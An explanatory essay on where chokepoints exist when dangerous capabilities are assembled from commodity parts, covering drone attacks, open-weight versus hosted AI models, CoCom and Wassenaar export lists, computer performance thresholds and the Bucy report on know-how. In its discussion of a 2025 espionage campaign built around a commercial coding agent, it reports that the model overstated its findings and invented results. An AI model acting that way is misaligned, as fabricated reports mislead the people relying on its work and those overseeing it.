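# Where chokepoints exist when dangerous capability is assembled from commodity parts

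## What makes a step in assembly a chokepoint

Some dangerous capabilities depend on a rare material or on a machine that only one factory makes. Others can be assembled from parts sold in shops or available free online. A government that wants to prevent such assembly can restrict the parts or the knowledge of how to combine them. Either restriction has to apply at a chokepoint, because the assembler will go around it anywhere else. A chokepoint is a step that nearly every route to the capability must pass through and at which somebody can refuse, delay or observe the assembler.

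On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the service targeted five airbases and damaged or destroyed aircraft at four. The drones were probably modified commercial models, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). They navigated with ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists use. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, who commented under footage of the attack that the program had "launched from my basement 18 years ago". The Ukrainian service added explosives and found a way to get the drones near the airfields, and by its own account the operation took more than a year of work.

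The drones, the autopilot and the explosives are components, meaning parts, materials, programs or services that go into a capability and that different people can supply separately. The year of work partly produced integration know-how, the knowledge of how to choose, combine, adjust and test components until the whole works. Some of that knowledge goes into manuals. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down. Researchers disagree about how far the lack of it stops somebody who already has the parts.

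Components such as these are dual-use, with civilian uses as well as dangerous or military ones. Governments usually try to limit their spread with export controls, which require a government licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. American rules can also require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

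In AI the central component is the model, a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. An open-weight model is one whose learned numerical parameters (its weights) anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and customers reach it over a network, so the provider can withdraw access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

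An agent scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act, so that it can carry out long tasks without any change to the model itself. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, an autonomous agent powered by OpenAI's GPT-4 through a scaffold. A case comparable to the Ukrainian drones came in 2025, when a state-sponsored group built a framework around a commercial coding agent and set it to spy on roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and independent analysts found the novelty in the orchestration and the volume.

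### Five tests

People now use the word "chokepoint" for almost any shortage. Wood (2026) objects in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, a Wilson Center paper, that the term then no longer identifies the particular places where targeted action has outsized effects. Five conditions help keep it useful. The step must be necessary, and it must have few suppliers. Someone must still be able to refuse supply after the first release, and must be able to tell dangerous use from ordinary use. A substitute must take a long time to find.

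An input is necessary only if every recipe for the capability uses it, including recipes that nobody has yet had reason to try. ArduPilot steered the drones in June 2025, but a planner who could not get it would have looked for another autopilot or hired someone to write one. Computing power for AI comes much closer to being necessary, because nobody has a recipe for a large model that leaves out the chips. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) treats AI as a stack of inputs in which models need computing power, computing power needs chips, and chips need electricity and refined minerals.

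The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is a standard measure of how concentrated a market is among its suppliers. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares and multiplies the sum by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000, two equal suppliers score 5,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu gives 10,000 to the machines that print the most advanced chips, because the Dutch company ASML is their only maker. The advanced packaging that binds logic and memory into an AI chip scores 8,100. Use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, roughly the same as a market with nine equal providers.

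The index needs care when a government is the one refusing to supply, because the number of firms doesn't matter if the government has authority over all of them. When leading AI models are grouped by the developer's country instead of by firm, the index is about 5,539 for 2026, on provisional figures through July, because nearly all of them come from the United States and China. A competition authority would consider that very concentrated, but it may be no use to an export-control office, because the buyer can turn to the other country if the two will not act together. Officials call this problem foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get a controlled item in comparable quality from a supplier outside the controls. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, states a strict rule that a controller holds a chokepoint only where a flow runs through a single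 conduit.

A supplier of physical goods can still refuse buyers after the first release, but a developer can't withdraw a file that people have already downloaded. China put gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024, long after American firms had started buying it. A company that hosts a model can similarly monitor and limit usage, revoke an account, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a download ends all of these powers over that copy. By August 2026 people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Copying also increases the number of potential suppliers, since everyone who holds the file can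 pass it on. A control on open weights therefore has to act before release or on something other than the weights.

Dangerous use is hard to tell from ordinary use when the parts arrive one at a time. In 2003 Scott MacLeod of the *New Zealand Herald* visited Bruce Simpson, an internet developer who was building a cruise missile in his garage near Auckland. Simpson had ordered radio-control gear, satellite positioning equipment and a video camera from overseas websites, and all of it had passed easily through customs. The customs service's head of investigations said that many imports were innocuous by themselves but could be dangerous if somebody altered them or used them with other items. An officer inspecting one GPS receiver could not have told what it was for. Someone who saw the whole order might have guessed, and Simpson had announced the project on his website. Customs did not stop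 him, but the tax department bankrupted him over unpaid taxes, according to AFP's *Iran Woos New Zealand DIY Cruise Missile Builder* (2003). A supplier who cannot tell the uses apart has to refuse everybody or nobody, and refusing everybody would deprive hobbyists of the parts.

Time to a substitute depends on switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The same work observes that restrictions hurt most at the start and then encourage stockpiling, substitution and parallel industries. China, for example, makes about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, but the metal is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores, so Akimitsu concludes that the concentration arose from who built refineries and that industrial policy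 can change it. Control over such an input provides lead time, the period by which a control delays others in reaching a capability, but not permanent denial.

Skill fits these conditions badly. It is often necessary and slow to replace, and largely for that reason a US Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy argued in 1976 that controls should concentrate on know-how. But everyone who has a skill can supply it, so even the most expensive step in an assembly may have nobody who can block it by refusing. Wood therefore treats a shortage of skilled workers as a capacity gap, unless the skill is concentrated in a specific place whose failure would block a larger system.

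### Cutting off and watching

The best-known theory of chokepoints concerns networks. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, start from the observation that networks of money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can then do two different things. It can cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or it can stay quiet and read what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe many. (A chokepoint in the wider sense, a step at which somebody can refuse, delay or observe, allows for both.)

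Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. Its founders wanted something faster than telex and did not intend it for coercion, but the United States and its allies became able to demand information from SWIFT and to shut others out of it. On the internet, the United States could conduct surveillance on a vast scale but could not cut others off, because it lacked the domestic institutions to make its internet companies exclude them, and because several administrations thought an open network served the country better. To use a hub as a chokepoint, a state therefore also needs jurisdiction over it and laws that let it use that jurisdiction. Those laws may allow surveillance but not exclusion.

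Farrell and Newman say explicitly that the theory has limits. Oil has enough sellers that no single point controls the market, and the same is true of other commodities that have many suppliers and don't need a shared network. Most motors, cameras and GPS receivers fit that description. If the theory identifies any leverage over commodity parts, it is probably in the services people use to find, pay for and run them.

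Watching also has practical advantages over refusal. The watcher doesn't have to decide at the time of sale whether a buyer is dangerous, because records can be reviewed later. Refusal also alerts the target, which may then look for alternatives. When the United States moved to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips, and Western threats to use SWIFT against Russia prompted a search for other payment systems. A developer that hosts its own model can both monitor use and refuse it. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign on a system it ran itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that customer checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment all require the developer to keep control of the interface, which an open-weight release gives up.

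### What a control costs the assembler

Suppose an assembler knows every complete recipe for a capability and uses the cheapest, which costs C. Let A be the cost of the cheapest recipe that doesn't use a particular input. A control on that input, however strict, adds at most A − C to the assembler's cost, because the assembler can switch to the other recipe. If a smuggler will supply the input at a premium of k, the increase is the smaller of k and A − C.

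In an invented example, assembly requires three inputs: a motor that costs 10 units, a controller that costs 20 and skill that costs 100. If a government bans the controller, the next best one costs 35. If it blocks teaching, the assembler has to learn by trial and error, which raises the cost of skill to 300. Then somebody releases free software that does most of the skilled work, and the cost of skill falls to 5.

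| Situation | Motor | Controller | Skill | Total | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 | 20 | 100 | 130 | |
| Ban on the controller | 10 | 35 | 100 | 145 | 15 (12%) |
| Denial of teaching | 10 | 20 | 300 | 330 | 200 (154%) |
| Free software, no control | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 | |
| Free software, denial of teaching | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| Free software, ban on the controller | 10 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 15 (43%) |

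Denying teaching is by far the stronger control until the software appears, after which it achieves nothing because nobody needs the teacher. The ban on the controller then appears more effective, raising the total cost by 43 percent instead of 12, but only because the rest of the recipe has become cheap. The ban still adds the same 15 units. An assembler who has the software and faces the ban pays 50, far less than the 130 that the capability cost without either.

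The percentages follow from a standard result, which Akimitsu uses for AI hardware, that a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. The controller is 15 percent of the original cost and its substitute costs 75 percent more, which raises the total by 12 percent. With the software, the controller is 57 percent of the cost, so the same substitution raises the total by 43 percent. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise barely matters. The threat is that there will be none to buy, in which case A in the model is enormous, or no such recipe exists for now.

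Whether 15 units matter depends on who wants the capability and what they can spend. The ban shuts out people whose budgets lie between 130 and 145 in the original case, and between 35 and 50 once the software is free. If many more people have small budgets than large ones, the same ban may stop more people once the software is free, although many more will also get through. A ban on teaching would not affect a trained engineer, who already has the skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, pictures this as a ladder that each actor has already partly built, and AI as something that may supply the missing rungs.

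The same reasoning applies to releasing the software. Its uplift, meaning how much more somebody can do with it than with what they could already get, is 95 units in the example. If another free program had already brought skill down to 8, the uplift would be 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar comparison for open-weight models, called marginal risk, which is the extra risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

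The model omits a good deal, including some factors that favour controls. One is detection. A ban that adds only 15 units to the cost may push the buyer towards a dealer who keeps records or asks questions, and the government may care more about learning the buyer's name than about adding 15 units. Another is deterrence. A fine of 500 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction adds an expected cost of 50 for a buyer who calculates the risk, more than three times what the ban adds, though it adds nothing for a foreign intelligence service beyond the reach of the courts. The model also ignores delay. It counts a substitute controller at 35 units the same whether it arrives next week or in two years, but a two-year delay may be all a government wants if it is using the time to build defences.

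The largest omission is probably the chance of failure. If each attempt works with probability p, and the assembler can keep trying, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by p. Suppose the original recipe works eight times in ten, but the new one works only four times in ten because the substitute controller is unreliable. A ban that seemed to raise the cost by 12 percent then raises the expected cost from 162.5 units to 362.5, an increase of 123 percent. This calculation is still simplified, since a failed attempt may also teach the assembler something, injure him, or bring the police. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Woodward and Rogoyski report, the model failed by overstating its findings and inventing results, and the operators had to check its work by hand.

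## Lists of controlled goods: CoCom and computer performance thresholds

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies tried to raise the Soviet Union's costs by restricting components. Their companies needed permission to sell listed goods to the Soviet bloc. The governments agreed on the lists in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. By 1987 its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland.

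### How a product got onto the list

CoCom had separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Members seldom argued about weapons or reactors, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Most of the committee's work concerned the industrial list, which included jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers.

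*The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1987 study *Balancing the National Interest*, gives three grounds for putting a product on the industrial list. A product could qualify if its main use was in making or operating weapons, if it embodied unique know-how that would directly help the Soviet bloc make weapons, or if it filled a gap that the bloc was unlikely to close by itself within a reasonable time.

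CoCom's members reviewed the list every few years. Governments submitted proposals to add, remove or redefine items four months before a review began, and others answered with counterproposals. Delegates then went through the drafts in two rounds. An item went onto the list only if every member agreed, and the revised list took effect 60 days later. To prepare the American position, technical groups from several departments asked who else could make the product, what it was good for, whether a buyer could substitute something else, and whether an engineer could work out the technology by taking the product apart. They also looked for keystone items, the specialised items without which otherwise ordinary equipment cannot do the job.

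Many entries needed a technical limit so that governments would not have to license every machine tool. The American list, which included everything on CoCom's and more, covered pulse modulators (devices that supply short bursts of power to equipment such as radar) if their peak power exceeded 20 megawatts or their pulses lasted less than 0.1 microseconds. Limits also determined how strict a control was. Every member had to approve exports of the most sophisticated listed computers, while a government could approve exports of the simplest ones on its own and report the sales afterwards.

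No formula produced these limits. The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* reports that the expert panel behind the 1987 study tried to write better criteria for choosing what to control and gave up. The panel found no agreed way to decide how advanced a technology must be to count as militarily critical. One official might restrict only parts for weapons, while another might add factory equipment or even subsidised grain, since cheap grain would free Soviet resources for arms.

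The length of the list changed with politics as well as technology. By one estimate that OTA reproduced, it had 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 in July 1958. In 1976 it had 149.

### Exceptions and national licences

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, and officials in the other member states studied the product, the buyer and the intended use. Delegates met weekly in Paris to decide, and a single objection blocked the sale. The rules allowed 18 days for an answer, with extensions, but the American review often took longer.

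In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests for exceptions. They approved 836 and refused 31, and the United States objected in 30 of the 31 refused cases. Applicants withdrew another 44, and 176 were still pending. The refusal rate of about 3 percent understates how much the controls restricted trade, since it leaves out sales that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom stopped granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union but still granted them for Eastern Europe.

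CoCom could not impose penalties, and its decisions did not legally bind its members. A government could cite its national interest and go ahead with a sale that the others had refused. A State Department official told OTA that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. Each member licensed exports under its own laws. When a company in one member state bought a listed product from another, the importing government took responsibility for preventing its resale to the Soviet bloc. The United States also required foreign companies to get American permission before reselling American goods. Most allies rejected this claim of authority, and the National Academies found that foreign companies' compliance was very poor.

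### What the evidence shows about delay

The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprinted a CIA account, published the same year, of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology through legal purchases, illegal resale through front companies, and espionage. Soviet and East European buyers had obtained hundreds of pieces of chipmaking equipment, covering every stage from preparing the silicon to testing the finished chip. The CIA estimated that this equipment, if combined, could meet all of the Soviet military's need for high-quality microelectronics.

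The purchases show that some technology got past the embargo, but not how much the embargo delayed Soviet access to it. A list of successful purchases also leaves out failed attempts. The CIA asserted, partly on the word of a former Soviet intelligence officer, that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union hundreds of millions of dollars and years of development. It also asserted that the West would have to spend far more on countering the resulting weapons than it had earned from legal sales, but conceded that this was "difficult to quantify".

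Its example of ball bearings is more informative. Soviet industry lagged in making the small precision bearings that missile guidance needs, and in the 1970s it legally bought American grinding machines to make them. The CIA judged that Soviet machines could probably have produced good enough bearings over a longer period, if the factories had discarded an abnormally large share of their output. To use invented figures, if nine in ten bearings from the American machines were usable but only one in ten from the Soviet machines, each usable bearing would take nine times as many attempts on the Soviet machines. An embargo on the grinders could have forced Soviet factories to make those extra attempts only if other suppliers had cooperated. Several other countries made similar machines with lower output, and a few of those machines would have produced enough bearings for the missile designers.

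The best-known breach of CoCom's rules came soon afterwards. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers, with Toshiba Machine making the machines and Kongsberg supplying the controllers. The US government maintained that the machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect, and the House of Representatives and the Japanese government moved to impose sanctions on Toshiba. Norwegian police investigating the sale also found that the French company Forest-Liné had exported milling machinery worth tens of millions of dollars.

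The illegal sale is well established, but its effect on submarines is harder to isolate because a propeller is only one source of a submarine's noise. If the American claim is right, it partly supports the case for the list, because it implies that the Soviet navy lacked good enough machines until two companies broke the rules. CoCom could refuse permission for such a sale, but it relied on officials in Tokyo and Oslo to check what was being shipped.

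The National Academies panel accepted that acquisitions had sometimes helped the Soviet Union modernise its weapons, but noted that a high proportion of the important ones came through espionage, which export licences do not prevent. The panel believed that diversion would have been considerably worse without the tighter enforcement of the early 1980s. It could not measure the benefit, because neither the government nor most of the affected industries had kept the necessary data.

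McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, that CoCom's impact became clear when the Soviet bloc collapsed and outsiders saw how poor its technology was. The poor technology is weak evidence of CoCom's impact, because the Soviet Union also lacked the commercial industry that drove much Western innovation and would probably have lagged without an embargo. CoCom probably delayed some Soviet programmes, but nobody has shown by how long.

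### How foreign availability hollows out a list

Where there is foreign availability, the buyer gets the goods from another country and the company that obeys the rules loses the sale. For example, the United States refused to supply certain equipment for Soviet oceanographic survey ships, but according to the Congressional Research Service reprint, the ships were fitted with equipment from other Western countries instead. Allies could supply it because the American list was longer than CoCom's.

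A 1985 American statute required the Commerce Department to remove an item from its list if buyers could get it from suppliers beyond CoCom's control and negotiations had failed to stop the supply within 18 months. The office that assessed this foreign availability completed 20 assessments in about four years and found it in only three. The National Academies panel blamed disputes between departments and said that the Defense Department had in effect gained a veto over findings it disliked. Products that anybody could buy therefore stayed on the list, and several allies argued that these entries made the whole list less credible and harder to enforce.

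Some products were too common to control even if every government cooperated. The panel called certain personal computers and memory chips "technological commodities" because companies made and stored so many of them, in so many places, that nobody could track them all.

Foreign availability is often a matter of degree. A buyer who switches suppliers may get a slower machine, or one without spare parts and technical support, which can still delay the buyer's work. Before calling a product "available", an official has to judge whether the difference matters for the use the government fears. The ball bearing case shows that a much slower machine can be good enough.

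### Computers assembled from permitted machines

Supercomputers once seemed well suited to a list of controlled goods, because before the 1990s only a few existed and American companies made almost all of them. The United States restricted them because they helped with nuclear weapons design, codebreaking and other military work.

The Commerce Department scored each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The score depended mostly on the processor's clock rate, the number of steps it could take each second. It left out how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory and move it between its parts. In 1997, a group of officials, industry representatives and academics found that real performance could differ from the score by a factor of two.

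In 1996 the department divided countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Exports to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, were essentially banned. The argument was mostly about tier 3, some 50 countries including China, Russia and India. The limit for these countries at first depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace how the limits rose.

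| Date | A licence was needed above (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 2,000 (military), 7,000 (civilian) | Tier 3 |
| 1999, announced | 6,500 (military), 12,300 (civilian) | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |

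The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer, an ordinary office purchase, scored between 6,000 and 12,000. In 1996 a Chinese military laboratory would have needed an American licence for a machine with that score.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, examined how officials chose these figures. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that the government based the August 2000 limit on a sales forecast. Manufacturers expected computers with eight processors and a score of 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001, so the government set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The law also required the President to tell Congress about every military use the new limit would permit. An earlier study for the government had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers up to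 that level, but the President's report mentioned only 22.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had also not worked out how particular countries might use such computers or how powerful the machines would have to be. Without that knowledge, officials could identify which computers had become common but had no firm basis for deciding which were dangerous.

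Meanwhile, engineers had learned to build powerful computers by connecting many ordinary ones into clusters. Software divides a large calculation among the machines, which each work on one part and exchange results over a network. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed in February 2000 that people had used readily available components to build clusters with scores of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set that August.

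A limit on single machines could not hold because buyers could combine machines that each fell below it. The fastest mass-market processors in August 2000 scored between 3,000 and 4,000. Twenty of them at 3,500 add up to 70,000, though a real cluster performs below that total because its machines have to wait for one another's data. No individual purchase came near the limit. Raising it to 70,000 would not have helped, since a buyer could have added more machines. A Commerce Department advisory committee considered three other ways of scoring computers, but GAO concluded that none solved this problem.

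The control failed because buyers could replace a restricted American supercomputer with a room full of unrestricted computers, many of which American companies could sell legally. Foreign suppliers had little to do with the failure. GAO found in 1998 that American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, that manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries, and that computers above 2,000 MTOPS did not seem to be available there from foreign sources without restriction. The control was therefore sound by the usual test of foreign availability.

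Clusters could not do everything that a supercomputer could. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China, India and elsewhere knew how to build them, but that running them was harder. Operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between computers, disks and archives, and without a manufacturer's software they did much of this by hand. Some military calculations also need so much communication between processors that a loosely connected cluster handles them badly. The limit on single machines therefore still made computing harder, but the difficulty came from a shortage of integration know-how and shrank as people gained experience and shared software. Product lists did little to control this kind of knowledge, as the Bucy task force had complained in 1976.

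Officials in Washington disagreed about the controls. A Stanford study that shaped the 1996 limits had concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective. GAO objected that the study lacked evidence that such computers could not be controlled. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but a 1998 law required him to keep them. A year later the Bush administration raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough analysis.

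### What defenders of lists reply

The moderate position on export controls that OTA described in 1979 was that a communist state could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, by finding another supplier or by developing the product at greater cost. Supporters of CoCom did not generally claim that it could keep a product from the Soviet Union forever. On this view, a list works if it makes acquisition slower, harder or more expensive, so examples of leaks don't prove that it failed. The claim that a list worked is hard to test, though, because its defenders would have to show what the Soviet Union would have achieved without the list.

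Controls are more workable when an essential item has few makers. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries, which they could do without persuading all of CoCom. Even so, in 1993 the United States raised its limit under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

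Chipmaking equipment is the best current test. The Soviet Union could collect what it needed from many companies, a few machines at a time. The most advanced chips now depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes and which print patterns on silicon with very short-wavelength light. Each machine is enormous and needs regular servicing by ASML, so the company keeps some power after the sale. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew a licence to ship one to a Chinese customer. American controls have since extended to other technology that supports advanced chip production in China. MeriTalk, a technology news site, reports that they also require licences for some Americans who help develop advanced semiconductors.

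China's chipmakers then found a way around part of the restriction. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made on an older kind of lithography machine. Such machines can print finer patterns than they were designed for if the factory exposes the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so the factory makes fewer good chips for its money. In the terms of the cost model, denying the best machine left a substitute recipe that was more expensive and failed more often, which is roughly what defenders of lists promise. But it also means that a single maker does not guarantee a chokepoint for every product that its machine can make, and the older machines became the next thing to control. Governments could at least identify and count those machines, which was impossible with desktop computers.

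### What the Wassenaar Arrangement dropped

CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to target, and they closed it in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. In July 1996, a larger group that included Russia completed negotiations on a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement now has 42 members.

Wassenaar kept common lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. When deciding what to list, members consider whether a product is available from outside the group and whether they can control its export effectively and describe it clearly and objectively. They have extended the dual-use list beyond physical goods, adding some intrusion software in 2013. In December 2005 they also replaced MTOPS with a weighted count of a computer's arithmetic operations on long numbers. The new measure described modern processors better, but a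 buyer could still link several computers that each fell below the limit.

The main thing Wassenaar dropped was the veto over exports. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members report on their transfers twice a year and tell one another about certain refusals within 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that another member can then sell the same product to the same buyer, a practice officials call undercutting.

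But changes to the lists still need every member's agreement. In 2022 and 2023 members proposed controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, but Russia, then under sanctions for its invasion of Ukraine, objected. The Netherlands, Spain and the United States adopted national rules instead, and other countries, including Britain and Canada, introduced corresponding controls from 2024.

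## Controls on know-how: the Bucy report and what followed

CoCom's lists mainly covered goods. In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked a task force of the Defense Science Board, its panel of outside advisers, how strategic technology was leaving the United States and what the government should do about it. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the task force. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report. It concluded that officials wrongly gave the sale of a finished machine as much attention as a contract to teach a foreign factory how to build one, although the contract would do far more for Soviet industry.

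Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. Most of their members were executives in those industries, including Gordon Moore of Intel. All four groups decided that design and manufacturing know-how, meaning the detail of how to do things, mattered more than anything else the government could control. The basic science of jet engines was largely public, and the valuable knowledge was in design and development, while for chips it was in manufacturing. The airframe group wrote of "corporate memory", the experience that an organisation builds up by working together.

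The task force also stressed that know-how, once released, "can neither be taken back nor controlled". It therefore rejected a common compromise in export licensing, which was to allow a sale if the buyer promised civilian use. An engineer who has learned to make chips for calculators still knows how to make them when his ministry moves him to missiles. Users could also gain know-how from some finished products. American companies that sold large computers to the Soviet bloc sometimes had to keep staff on site and report every month on how the machine was used. The task force objected that Soviet programmers gained experience from running the computer whatever it was calculating, and that a seller had little reason to report its own customer.

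### Seventeen ways to transfer technology

The report ranks 17 ways technology passes from one organisation to another and rates each way in each of the four industries.

| Rank | Ways of transferring technology | Typical rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Turnkey factories (plants that the supplier builds and hands over ready to run); licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in high-technology fields | High |
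| 6–9 | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how | Medium to high |
| 10–12 | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits | Mostly low to medium |
| 13–17 | Licences without know-how; product sales without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits | Low |

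The order follows how actively the supplier takes part. In the most effective arrangements, the receiver asks for specific information, tries it out, and asks again when something new comes up, usually for several years. The receiver also needs a clear goal, a few people who already understand the field, and an industry that can supply parts and instruments. The task force thought the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these.

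Licences appear in three places on the list because deals called licences can transfer very different things. A bare patent licence gives permission to make something but no instruction in how to make it, and companies often bought one only after they had worked out the process themselves. A licence that comes with years of teaching ranks second on the list.

Product sales rank near the bottom because the subcommittees found that reverse engineering a product rarely reveals current methods of making it. A microscope shows a chip's circuits, for example, but not the sequence of temperatures and cleaning steps that produced a usable chip. The report therefore recommended judging a product by what it enables the buyer to do, and approving most commercial sales quickly. It acknowledged that products and brochures help a follower somewhat, because knowing which approach succeeded lets the follower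 stop spending money on the others.

The task force called its ranking arbitrary and warned against treating it as a measurement. The close agreement among the four groups is some evidence for the ranking, but all four drew on the experience of large American manufacturers. Freer product sales would also have suited those manufacturers, although the task force asked them to give up lucrative licences and joint ventures in return.

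Manufacturing equipment was the main exception to the advice about products, especially a keystone item that would complete a production line. The report gave computer-controlled equipment as a frequent example, because it is precise and an operator can reprogram it to make something else. A keystone item is also much easier to describe on a list than know-how is, and a customs officer can find it in a shipment.

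### Small steps and jumps

The task force did not expect controls to preserve an American lead forever. A country that is behind gains from its own work and from what it learns through publications, products and visits, while the leader has nobody to learn from, so the gap tends to close by itself.

The report draws this as a set of curves, but simple arithmetic shows the same thing. Suppose the United States is 20 units ahead in some technology. Both countries improve equally through their own work, and the follower gains another 2 units a year from general diffusion, so it catches up in 10 years. An American company then offers the follower a licence that includes teaching and would close 12 units of the gap. If the government allows it, only 8 units remain and the follower catches up in 4 years, so refusing the licence preserves 6 years of lead time. If the gap had already shrunk to 4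 units, refusal could preserve at most 2 years, because the follower would catch up by then anyway.

The task force called technology that advances in such small steps evolutionary, and recommended that officials compare what the buyer would gain now with what it would soon learn by itself. For revolutionary advances, which are jumps that depart from existing practice, it recommended that the government refuse to release any key element. If a jump put the United States 60 units ahead, the follower would need 30 years to catch up at the same rate of diffusion. The task force expected diffusion to be slower at first, because few people would understand the advance and its owners would know what it was worth.

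The distinction is clear in the arithmetic but harder for officials to apply. They have to know how good the other country's factories are and how fast they are improving, and they may not recognise a revolutionary advance until it has spread. The same know-how can also be a small step for one buyer and a large one for another.

### The list that nobody used for licensing

Congress adopted the task force's approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The act required the Defense Department to compile a Militarily Critical Technologies List (Overly, 1985, *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979*). The department had to give most weight to design and manufacturing know-how, keystone equipment, and goods that came with sophisticated instructions. The Commerce Department would then add the entries to its own control list, which exporters had to obey.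 If the two departments disagreed, the President would decide.

In October 1980 the Defense Department published 17 categories, including software, semiconductors, telecommunications, vehicles and chemicals. Almost every engineer in American industry would have worked with at least one of them. The department kept a fuller list secret until November 1984, when it released the list as part of a wider effort to slow the flow of technology to the Soviet bloc (Halloran, 1984, *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*).

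Commerce officials had complained by 1982 that the list was too vague to use in licensing decisions. GAO's *Defense Technologies* reported in 2006 that the list rarely informed export decisions, though that was its main purpose. The Defense Department responded by doubling the list's budget to $4 million and ordering an update of every section every two years. In 2011 the department cut the funding to about $1.5 million, stopped the updates and took the public version off the internet.

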